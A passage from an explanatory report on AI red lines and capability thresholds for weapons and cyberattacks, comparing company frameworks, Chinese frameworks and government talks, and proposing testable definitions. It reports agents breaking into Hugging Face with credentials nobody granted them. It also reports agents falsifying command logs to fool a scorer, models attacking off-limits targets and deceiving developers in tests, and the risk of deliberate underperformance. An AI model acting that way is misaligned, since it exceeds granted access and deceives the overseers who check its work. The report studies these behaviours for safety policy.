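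Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first disclosure gives a figure for financial losses. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. If 40 engineers spent 15 working days on this at $1,000 a day each, their time would cost $600,000. The true figure could be several times higher, but a loss of a few million dollars is borderline "serious" for a technology company and far below the $1 billion in California's law. The theft of private code and credentials might count as "equivalent harm", especially if somebody else obtained them, but the signers didn't say how to decide this.

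The intrusion is much stronger evidence of an ability to cause serious losses. The agents held credentials for Hugging Face's production database and could change parts of its computing infrastructure. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent had only simulated its destructive requests to the company's cloud services, testing the commands without carrying them out. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have sent the same requests for real, or demanded a ransom. Good backups might have limited the harm to Hugging Face, but many other companies have weaker defences. The prototype therefore very probably crossed the red line, even if this attack did not cause the kind of loss the signers described.

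Experts have mostly described the event as a sign of worse to come. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot". According to Defense One (2026), she also called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving. These judgements about danger and scale don't settle whether the losses were serious. But "warning shot" fairly describes an attack in which the ability was present and most of the possible damage did not happen.

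### How the developers' definitions apply

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity, so Sol was at most High. Sol's part in the intrusion is consistent with that rating. One Sol agent repeated another agent's technique and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the company's controls blocked its attempts to go much further.

The prototype is a harder case. OpenAI did not designate it Critical, although it concluded in its incident report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That finding is very close to OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which covers new attack strategies against hardened targets.

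OpenAI could reply that the agents benefited from exposed credentials, that hundreds of them pooled their work, or that their strategy was not really new. The second reply is weak because Astra also had dozens of helpers in the trials that supported its rating. The other two are reasonable, but they imply that OpenAI used "hardened" more loosely when describing the incident than when rating models. The difference matters because a Critical rating would have required safeguards while OpenAI was still developing the prototype.

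Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does not apply because, as in the imagined theft of $50 million, there was no human attacker. Its closest rules cover models that can evade basic oversight. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had falsified records to make it look as if they ran one command when they ran another. They developed this technique to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the investigators found only small, obvious tests of it. This is some evidence of the ability to evade oversight, but it does not prove that the agents could have hidden the attack from a careful human. A break-in at one company falls well short of Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI.

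### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The cyberattack red line and OpenAI's cyber levels concern what AI systems can do, not what they are likely to do. In the July intrusion, the agents' skill mattered, but so did their tendency to use it on a target that nobody had assigned.

OpenAI traced this tendency partly to training, which had rewarded some agents for cheating or for probing the systems around them. Agents that kept working on an impossible task also became more likely to try something forbidden. Agents were influenced by each other's behaviour too. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

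A tendency can also change much faster than an ability. OpenAI found that models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products, although they knew as much about hacking as before. A red line based on tendency would therefore have to specify the test conditions, and a model that behaves well under those conditions might behave badly under others.

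### Do newer models attack without being asked?

The intrusion prompted OpenAI to build a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second copy of the prize placed in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked off-limits infrastructure in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs.

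Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so it looks more dangerous on a test of ability but safer on this test. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this kind of trap, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. The improvement is therefore some evidence that Astra learned a general tendency to stay within set limits.

OpenAI also warns against reading too much into the zero. The test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult hacking tasks, and Astra's reasoning often questioned whether the task was impossible on purpose. Even if testers ran a model 500 times and saw no attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent, which would mean about 120 attackers among 20,000 agents.

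AISI got a less reassuring result from a different simulation. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access apparently switched on. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). In some runs it wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, or first made useful contributions to win their trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

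Other AI models simulated everything that Astra touched, so no real project was at risk. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake and sometimes noticed mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But AISI points out that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated is a weak safeguard.

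OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models in simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking permission. The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents using credentials that nobody had given them.

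## Has anyone turned the red lines into measurable thresholds?

Chinese researchers have come closest. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework that adds lower "yellow lines" to the red ones and specifies tests for both. But its red line for biology differs from the Beijing one, and deciding whether a model has crossed a line still takes a lot of judgement. Scientists have repeatedly asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. The United States and China have no such agreement, and public accounts of their 2026 talks mention no thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks.

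### Yellow lines below the red ones

Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). (The 45° line on a graph represents safety improving as fast as capability.) A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests. A model above it might be about to cross a red line, so it would need stricter safety procedures. The paper presents the idea as a complement to company policies such as Anthropic's.

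The Beijing signers marked only the point at which harm would occur. Most of the companies' thresholds mark an earlier point, at which developers start taking precautions.

The 2025 framework turned this idea into a procedure with three levels of risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), developers should add protections and oversight before proceeding with a model that approaches a yellow line. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. These restrictions are milder than the Beijing statement, which rules out such systems altogether.

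One of the Shanghai framework's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A model that helped a beginner obtain a known pathogen would fit this wording directly. The Beijing line would probably cover such help too if the beginner wanted a weapon, but through its clause on the weapons conventions, not its clause on design. The Shanghai line is therefore closer than the Beijing line to OpenAI's High threshold. But like the Beijing line, the phrase itself gives no baseline or amount, so it doesn't separate serious help from the small amount a good textbook provides.

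The framework makes up for some of this vagueness by naming tests. For biology, these include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be useful for weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers research skills such as interpreting figures and correcting laboratory procedures. Anyone can run both tests and get a score. But the questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and a high score doesn't show that a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

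The laboratory and Concordia AI published Framework 2.0 in July 2026. It has separate red lines for biological, chemical and cyber risks, as well as for manipulation and loss of control. Separate lines make it easier to see when nobody has tested a model for chemical risks, a gap that OpenAI's combined biological and chemical rating can hide.

### Results for Chinese and Western models

The laboratory published its first results in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk and reports that no model had crossed any red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer answer would require detailed threat modelling.

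American companies reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July. Neither company had proof that its model had reached the threshold. This suggests that the yellow line, not the red one, is the closest equivalent to the companies' thresholds for known weapons.

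These results are now too old to show much about current models. A model that can take over AISI's hardest simulated network in a few hours is far beyond anything the laboratory tested in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February with harder cyber scenarios, but it covered only five risks and left out biology and chemistry, so it did not resolve the doubt about the yellow line for weapons.

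Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that gives each model a "Risk Index" for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that the highest index had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology and 17 percent for chemistry. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. Those of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined.

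GPT and Claude were among the most capable models, so a low index must largely reflect their safeguards, not low ability. Suppose the index were a model's ability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with an ability score of 90 that answers 5 percent of them would get 4.5, and a model with a score of 50 that answers 40 percent would get 20. The first model would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights and removed the safeguards, even though its index makes it look much safer.

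An index like this is useful for comparing the products people can use today, but it is a poor measure of whether a model has crossed the Beijing cyberattack line, at least if that line concerns the model without its safeguards. The index's units also have no fixed relation to attacks or losses, so a 31 percent rise does not mean 31 percent more danger.

Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026. The following month, its *AI Safety in China* announced that the indices had risen severalfold "as multiple models cross key threshold". The platform therefore now uses its own threshold, though a threshold on an index that counts safeguards differs from a limit on ability.

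### Models that anyone can download

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and most of the safeguards that American companies rely on stop working once the weights are public. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) published guidance for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 and ask how those lines should change when a developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model.

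They argue that a model with open weights should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability. They also want developers to test how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model by training it further, because a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. This firmly supports applying a red line to the bare model rather than the safeguarded system.

| Zone | What the developer should do with the weights |
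|---|---|
| Green | Release them in full, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers |
| Red | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

Developers decide which zone a model belongs in by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three factors come from the 2025 framework. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all four in "a holistic judgment" and give no separate test for each. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace society's ability to withstand the harm.

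Taking society's defences into account makes sense in principle, because the same hacking ability is more dangerous where hospitals run old software than where they install every fix. But it also makes the threshold very hard to measure. Under the framework, the same model can be above or below the line depending on the society that receives it. Published weights reach every society at once, so a developer would have to judge a model by the least protected country it could affect, or explain why not.

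Tse and colleagues also suggest comparing each open model with what is already available, since a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and accessible. This baseline shifts whenever someone releases a better model, so they recommend periodic reviews to catch small increases that add up. Even if no single release looks alarming, five releases that each raise the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth would together raise it by 61 percent.

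Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as their example of good practice. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This resembles Anthropic's staged approach to Mythos Preview, except that Z.AI can't undo the release of its weights. Tse and colleagues describe the stages but don't say what test result would have led Z.AI to keep the weights private, so outsiders can see that the company was careful without knowing where its limit was.

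### What other Chinese developers have promised

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers on their safety frameworks in November 2025. It listed a document for each of the five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since co-written the guidance on open weights, but its recommendations don't commit the company to stopping at a certain point.

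Under a newer version of Chinese companies' joint voluntary safety commitments, signatories should assess more thoroughly how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls this only "a possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which seems fair. The clause doesn't specify any weapon, level of ability or consequence, so a company could meet it with almost any assessment.

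Chinese government bodies have been more explicit about the dangers. In 2025, TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued the second edition of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, the framework warns of losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which is more kinds of weapon than any of the three American companies' thresholds cover. It also sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. The levels apply to AI applications of every kind, and a tester couldn't use them alone to decide whether a model helps too much with a nerve agent.

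Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese government white paper on arms control drew attention to the combination of AI and chemistry. It also reports that a Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same issue describes a senior legal scholar's proposal to give the central government the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. This power would give a red line legal force in China, but officials would still need to define when to use it.

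### How the scientists developed their own proposal

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists focused mainly on enforcement. Their statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. An international body could set standards for this and agree on ways to verify that each country applies them.

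The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), proposes requiring developers to give the authorities a "high-confidence" safety case before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed specified thresholds. Independent auditors would check it. The scientists thus used thresholds to determine which models need a safety case, and red lines to determine what it has to rule out.

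This is a sensible way to combine them, because a regulator can set a low, fairly crude threshold without banning anything. Suppose it required a safety case for any model that beat the average virologist on a written test. Many harmless models would exceed that score, but their developers could comply by writing a safety case, without having to delete the models. The Venice signers left the thresholds for others to specify.

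The next meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the meeting's main subject as misalignment, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the signers called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. They wanted the lines to be verifiable and to cover what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. The Hugging Face intrusion a year later showed why tendencies matter, but including them makes the lines harder to measure, because a model's tendencies change with its instructions.

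The London statement of April 2026 calls for tests of "meaningful uplift" in biology but still gives no figure for how much uplift is meaningful. In the two years since Beijing, the scientists have specified who should prove what to whom, but have barely clarified how large an effect would cross a red line.

### Governments and the 2026 deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised in a joint statement that AI could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The statement names the later steps of weapon-making, which the Beijing red line covers only through its clause on the weapons conventions, but it omits nuclear weapons and governments' own programs. It is closer to the companies' thresholds than to the red line. China took part in the summit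 but did not sign the statement.

The Seoul ministers also planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit's declaration contains none.

Scientists, politicians and campaigners tried again that September with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call said the lines should build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold all advanced developers to "shared thresholds", but it didn't choose between the companies' definitions.

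Participants at a workshop in Athens, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), discussed red lines for CBRN threats, offensive cyber capabilities and other areas, and considered whether each could be clearly defined, measured and politically accepted. Global Partners Digital (July 2026) asked the United Nations to include red lines in the official results of its AI dialogue, and asked governments to invest in the capacity to monitor them.

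Some support now comes from industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities, and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A legal limit on development would be much closer to a red line than the thresholds in most company policies. However, Microsoft begins cautiously, calling in its summary for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to place some capabilities off-limits. The Global Call's deadline is less than a month away and will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

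### Did American and Chinese officials discuss thresholds?

The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026 after a two-year gap. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a dialogue, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of upcoming talks on "AI protocols", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, the usual diplomatic language for talks without a detailed result.

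The presidents' summit in Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). They also planned another round of talks on risks and benefits for November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters.

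None of these accounts mentions a capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, though officials may have raised the subject in private. Experts from the two countries do share a concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, which Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss as common ground in *From Geneva*, drawing on Edelman's seven years in an unofficial dialogue.

An incident channel requires much less agreement than a threshold. If a runaway agent attacked a Chinese company from American servers, officials could use the channel to say whose agent it was and how to stop it, without first deciding whether the losses were "serious". They would still need a rough idea of which incidents to report, and that could become the first shared definition.

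The governments' earlier agreement on AI and weapons also set no measurable threshold. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easy to define, though hard to verify. A limit on how much a model may help a weapons designer is hard both to define and to verify.

### Comparing tests that each country keeps secret

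Even if the governments agreed on a definition, neither would want to show the other its best tests. A good set of questions about making a pathogen reveals which steps are difficult and what the answers are. An exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw not yet disclosed, is a weapon, and sharing it reveals that the government knows about the flaw. Chinese rules from 2021 also prohibit sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

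The countries could share a definition while keeping their test questions secret. They would then need to check that the two tests measure the same thing. For example, both could test the same ten openly available models and exchange only the rankings. If the rankings nearly matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's results. They would also have to agree on which experts to use for comparison.

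A matching ranking would not determine where to set the line. One government might set it at the average expert's score and the other at the score of the best expert in ten, so the same model could pass in one country and fail in the other. The negotiators would have to define the passing mark relative to people's scores, because raw scores from two secret tests are not directly comparable.

Arms control offers another method. In the late 1990s, American and Russian specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment that would measure a sealed container and show only whether it held more than an agreed mass of weapons plutonium, without revealing the warhead's design to inspectors. The countries never put the system into regular use, partly because each side had to be sure that the equipment had not been rigged and would not leak secrets. A sealed computer could in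 principle run one country's secret test on another's model and report only whether the model passed. It would raise the same worries, because it would hold both the test questions and the model's weights.

Cyber tests are easier to share than biology tests because testers in both countries can openly use a software flaw once a company has fixed it and its customers have installed the fix. A joint test could draw on newly published flaws every few months, much as OpenAI's newer browser test did. Testers could also use simulated company networks, which require no secrets from either government. Instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous for decades, so biology tests would have to rely more on harmless stand-ins.

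At least five of the Beijing signers, including Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan, sat on the steering committee of the scientific exchange behind *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). So did Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. These people could start turning the red lines into measurable thresholds.

Open weights also give the United States an advantage in testing. American officials can download a leading Chinese model and ask it secret questions on their own computers without anyone in China finding out. Chinese officials can't do the same with Astra or Claude. They would have to send their questions to an American company's servers, where the company could read them and its safeguards might block the answers. An agreement based on each side testing the other's models would therefore require American companies to grant a kind of access that Chinese developers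 already give everyone.

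## Which definitions could independent testers apply and agree on?

Independent testers could not apply any of the definitions as written and agree on the results. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and OpenAI's High threshold for known ones come closest, because both specify whom a model would help and what those people could use without it. But all three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and the Beijing signers gave testers no rule for deciding. Someone could rewrite either red line for testers to use, but the new version would leave out some dangers the original covers.

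### Six things a tester needs

The sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to set thresholds accepted a standard that Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, quote: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The companies didn't say who should be able to do this. If any competent tester should, a definition needs six things:

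1. An actor: who uses the model and with what skills and money, or a statement that the model works alone.
2. A baseline: what that person could use without the model.
3. A task that testers can try. For weapons, this has to be a harmless stand-in.
4. A size of harm, so that testers know how serious the task's real counterpart must be.
5. A rule that turns results into a verdict.
6. A judge other than the developer.

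The same results can put a model above or below a threshold, depending on how the definition treats uncertainty. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, AI could plausibly have made success on a typical task anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6 times as likely. Suppose a definition set the threshold at a doubling. The models in the trial would stay below it if testers had to prove a doubling to say a model had crossed, but would cross it if testers had to rule out a doubling to say a model had not.

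The first rule also gives developers a reason to run small trials, because these rarely prove anything. Under the second, developers benefit from running large trials, which fits the Beijing signers' demand that developers prove their models safe. OpenAI has sometimes followed the second rule as a voluntary precaution.

### How the definitions rate

In the tables below, "yes" means two careful testers would probably make the same choice, "partly" means they would have to fill a gap themselves, and "no" means the text gives them nothing definite. The first table covers weapons.

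| Definition | Actor | Baseline | Task | Size of harm | Verdict rule | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | No: "actors" can mean anyone | No: none given | Partly: design is a clear stage, but of any weapon | No: "mass destruction" has no figure | No: "substantially" has no amount | Partly: developers must convince others, but the signers don't say whom |
| OpenAI, High | Yes: novices with a basic relevant background | Yes: tools of 2021 | Partly: creating a known threat, with no stand-in named | Partly: general figures that don't decide the rating | Partly: marks for each test, then "holistic judgment" | No: OpenAI's leadership decides |
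| OpenAI, Critical | Partly: an undefined "expert", or the model alone | Partly: tools of 2021, but only in the general criteria | Partly: testers could try the automated cycle harmlessly, but not the expert's work | Partly: possibly millions of deaths, but only as background | Partly: preliminary marks, then judgement | No: OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Anthropic, non-novel | Yes: for example, people with an undergraduate science degree | No: none given | Partly: making and deploying a weapon, with no stand-in named | No: "catastrophic" has no figure | No: no tests fixed in advance | No: two Anthropic officers decide |
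| Anthropic, novel | Yes: a well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Yes: for example, the best AI models of 2023 | Partly: end-to-end work, but the stages can vary | Yes: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No: no tests fixed in advance | No: two Anthropic officers decide |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Partly: "low to medium resourced", with no amounts | Yes: no generative AI | No: undisclosed scenarios | No: "significant but not severe" has no figure | No: expert analysis without an alert threshold | No: an internal body decides |
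| Google DeepMind, CCL | Partly: "low to medium resourced", with no amounts | Yes: no generative AI | No: undisclosed scenarios | No: "severe" has no figure | Partly: an alert threshold, then analysis | No: an internal body decides |

The second table covers cyberattacks. It leaves out Anthropic, whose main policy has no cyber threshold.

| Definition | Actor | Baseline | Task | Size of harm | Verdict rule | Outside judge |
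|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Partly: the AI alone, but perhaps on a person's orders | Not needed: the AI helps nobody | Partly: an attack, but on no particular target | Partly: lost money, but no amount | No: no success rate | Partly: developers must convince others, but the signers don't say whom |
| OpenAI, High | Partly: "small organizations", but only in the legal framework | Partly: "existing bottlenecks", with no date | Partly: exploiting flaws, but "reasonably hardened" is vague | Partly: general figures that don't decide the rating | Partly: test results, then "holistic judgment" | No: OpenAI's leadership decides |
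| OpenAI, Critical | Yes: the model, without human intervention | Partly: zero-days need none, but "novel" has no reference point | Partly: working exploits, but "many" and "hardened" are vague | Partly: general figures that don't decide the rating | Partly: test results, then "holistic judgment" | No: OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | No: none named | Yes: no generative AI | No: undisclosed scenarios | No: "severe" has no figure | Partly: an alert threshold, then analysis | No: an internal body decides |

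Seven of the companies' nine thresholds get a "yes" for the actor, the baseline or both, while neither red line gets a "yes" for either. This is the companies' main advantage over the Beijing wording. They have it because they asked how a particular kind of person might do harm, which the signers of a one-sentence principle did not need to do.

Like the signers' red lines, the companies' thresholds still contain some vague terms. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" uplift leave each developer to decide how much is acceptable, which may make companies' results hard to compare. AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and noted that a model might enormously boost human hackers before it could automate their work.

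Google DeepMind's levels are the hardest for an outside tester to apply, because the company does not publish the scenarios behind them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a plausible biological attack could help someone carry it out. But the company could show the scenarios to a government institute in confidence, or publish the general features of each one, such as the attacker's budget.

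No definition is marked "yes" for its verdict rule or its judge. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it warns that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. It concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

Anthropic's policy provides for some independent review. The outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if a model reaches the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. A model that reached only the weapons thresholds would not trigger a review automatically. OpenAI uses outside testers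 when it thinks a model warrants them and suitable ones are available, but they supply evidence and OpenAI makes the final judgment.

### A testable weapons red line

The table below changes the weapons red line one step at a time. The numbers are examples, and a government could reasonably choose others.

| Beijing wording | Replacement | What testers gain | What the change excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
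| "AI systems" | An AI model without its safeguards | One fixed thing to test | Compliance by adding safeguards |
| "actors" | Teams of three biologists with doctorates and no experience of weapons work | People they can recruit | Novices, and state laboratories that have specialists |
| No baseline | The tools available in 2021 | A comparison that stays fixed as models improve | Almost nothing, but the comparison teams must avoid all current AI, even in search engines |
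| "design weapons of mass destruction" | Complete harmless tasks that resemble designing a biological weapon | Something they can safely try | Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons |
| No size of harm | A weapon able to kill at least 1,000 people | A guide to how demanding the tasks should be | Weapons for smaller attacks |
| The conventions clause | Deleted | No need to judge anyone's purpose | Production, stockpiling and small illegal programs |
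| "substantially increase" | A trial fails to rule out that the model doubles the teams' success rate | The same data always give the same verdict | Smaller increases, and any increase from a rate above 50 percent |
| No named judge | An institute with no financial ties to developers | The same examiner for every company | Abilities that only the developer's staff know how to bring out |

The new red line would prohibit any AI model that, when tested without its safeguards, doubles the share of such teams that succeed at the tasks, compared with teams using only tools available in 2021. Two institutes could run that trial separately and compare their results.

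The trial would be expensive. If 30 percent of teams succeed with or without the model, the testers would need about 75 teams in each group, or roughly 450 biologists in all, for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They would also need a cheap way to decide which models to put through the trial, since this verdict rule counts even a harmless model as crossing the line until a trial clears it. A written test could do this by clearing the models that score low.

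The exclusions are a more serious problem. The Beijing wording clearly covers a state laboratory's work on a nerve agent, but the new red line excludes it for two reasons. Covering both novices and trained teams for all four kinds of weapon would take eight red lines like this one, and secrecy would keep most institutes from testing the nuclear ones.

### A testable cyberattack red line

The cyberattack red line is easier to fix. The first change, again, is to test the model without its safeguards. "Autonomously" could then become "given only a goal, with no further human help". An attack would still count if a criminal ordered it, but not if a person then helped in even a small way, such as by opening a bank account to receive the money.

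Testers don't need a baseline here, but they should set a budget. A limit of $1,000 of computing per attempt would let them compare models fairly and exclude attacks that only a rich government could afford.

The task could be to take over a simulated company network where every security fix is installed within 30 days of release and login requires a second proof of identity. Both conditions are easy to check. A model that could take over only less secure networks would no longer cross the line. Many real companies have such networks, so a cautious government might choose a weaker one for the test. The task also leaves out attacks that don't involve taking over a network, such as tricking an accountant into making a payment.

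Testers could define the size of harm with a figure instead of the phrase "serious financial losses." They could build a network for which an insurer estimates that a week-long shutdown would cost a real company at least $10 million. This figure doesn't cover deaths or stolen secrets, which would need separate limits.

Testers could rule that a model crosses the line if it succeeds in even one of 60 attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of being cleared. But a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would be cleared more than half the time, and an attacker spending up to $100,000 on about 100 attempts could expect one to work. As attempts become cheaper, testers should require more failures before they clear a model.

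The last change is to have a public institute decide whether a model has crossed the line. AISI already runs tests much like this one. If its Zero Energy network met the conditions on size and protection, both of the Astra models that took it over would cross the rewritten line, and testers wouldn't have to agree on what "hardened" means.

### Limits on risk instead of ability

A government could instead limit the expected harm from a model, regardless of its capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on other industries to argue for such limits, and says it is unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level.

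More recent work explains how to set these limits but doesn't provide agreed numbers. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers and governments estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, then judge whether an increase is "minimal" or "substantial" against a suitable base case. The weapons red line lacks such a comparison. They also want a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, and would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better data. But they don't propose a standard scale of severity, and they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

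A calculation based on the insurance model in *Dark Speculation* (2025) shows why. In this model, incidents happen at random, each causes a loss of random size, and the expected yearly loss is the average number of incidents multiplied by the average loss. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, an AI model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The AI model then adds 20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year. If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 7 to 5,400.

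If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the best estimate is below it but the top of the range is above it. A margin of safety settles this by requiring the top of the range, or some point near it, to stay below the limit. Google DeepMind has a "safety buffer" below its critical levels, and OpenAI's governance framework refers to "appropriate safety margins", but neither company says how large its margin is.

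*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, separately from their capability measures. It notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Without a probability, that limit is incomplete, because a 1 in 10 chance of such a disaster is very different from a 1 in 10 million chance.

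Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading methods in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios. The other sets thresholds with a Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of each event depends on others. Analysts can update the network as new test results arrive. It handles attacks with several stages well because it can represent how one stage depends on another, such as a hacker having to get into a system before stealing files. But experts find it hard to supply reliable probabilities for a network, or for a scenario that has never happened.

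Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best method, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. They also note that "meaningful uplift" has no agreed measure. For now, a risk estimate is probably more useful for choosing a capability threshold than for replacing one. A government could use the estimate to decide whether a doubling of success is too high or too low a threshold, and testers could then check for the doubling.

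### Precision against breadth

Precise definitions have weaknesses too. Tests become saturated, as the two that OpenAI used to assess High capability in cybersecurity did, and can then no longer separate the most capable models. This matters less for a red line than for a ranking, because testers only need to know whether a model has crossed the line, not how far past it the model is. But that holds only for tests in which a top score is good evidence of danger.

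Developers and models can also game a test. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, a model designed DNA sequences and a prediction program scored them. OpenAI worried that a model might eventually score well by copying the program's mistakes, without understanding any more biology. A developer facing a ban might also train its model to fail the tested tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. Testers can make this harder by publishing the rule but keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often. All tests of this kind are less reliable if a model can underperform on purpose, a danger that IDAIS anticipated in its red line on deception.

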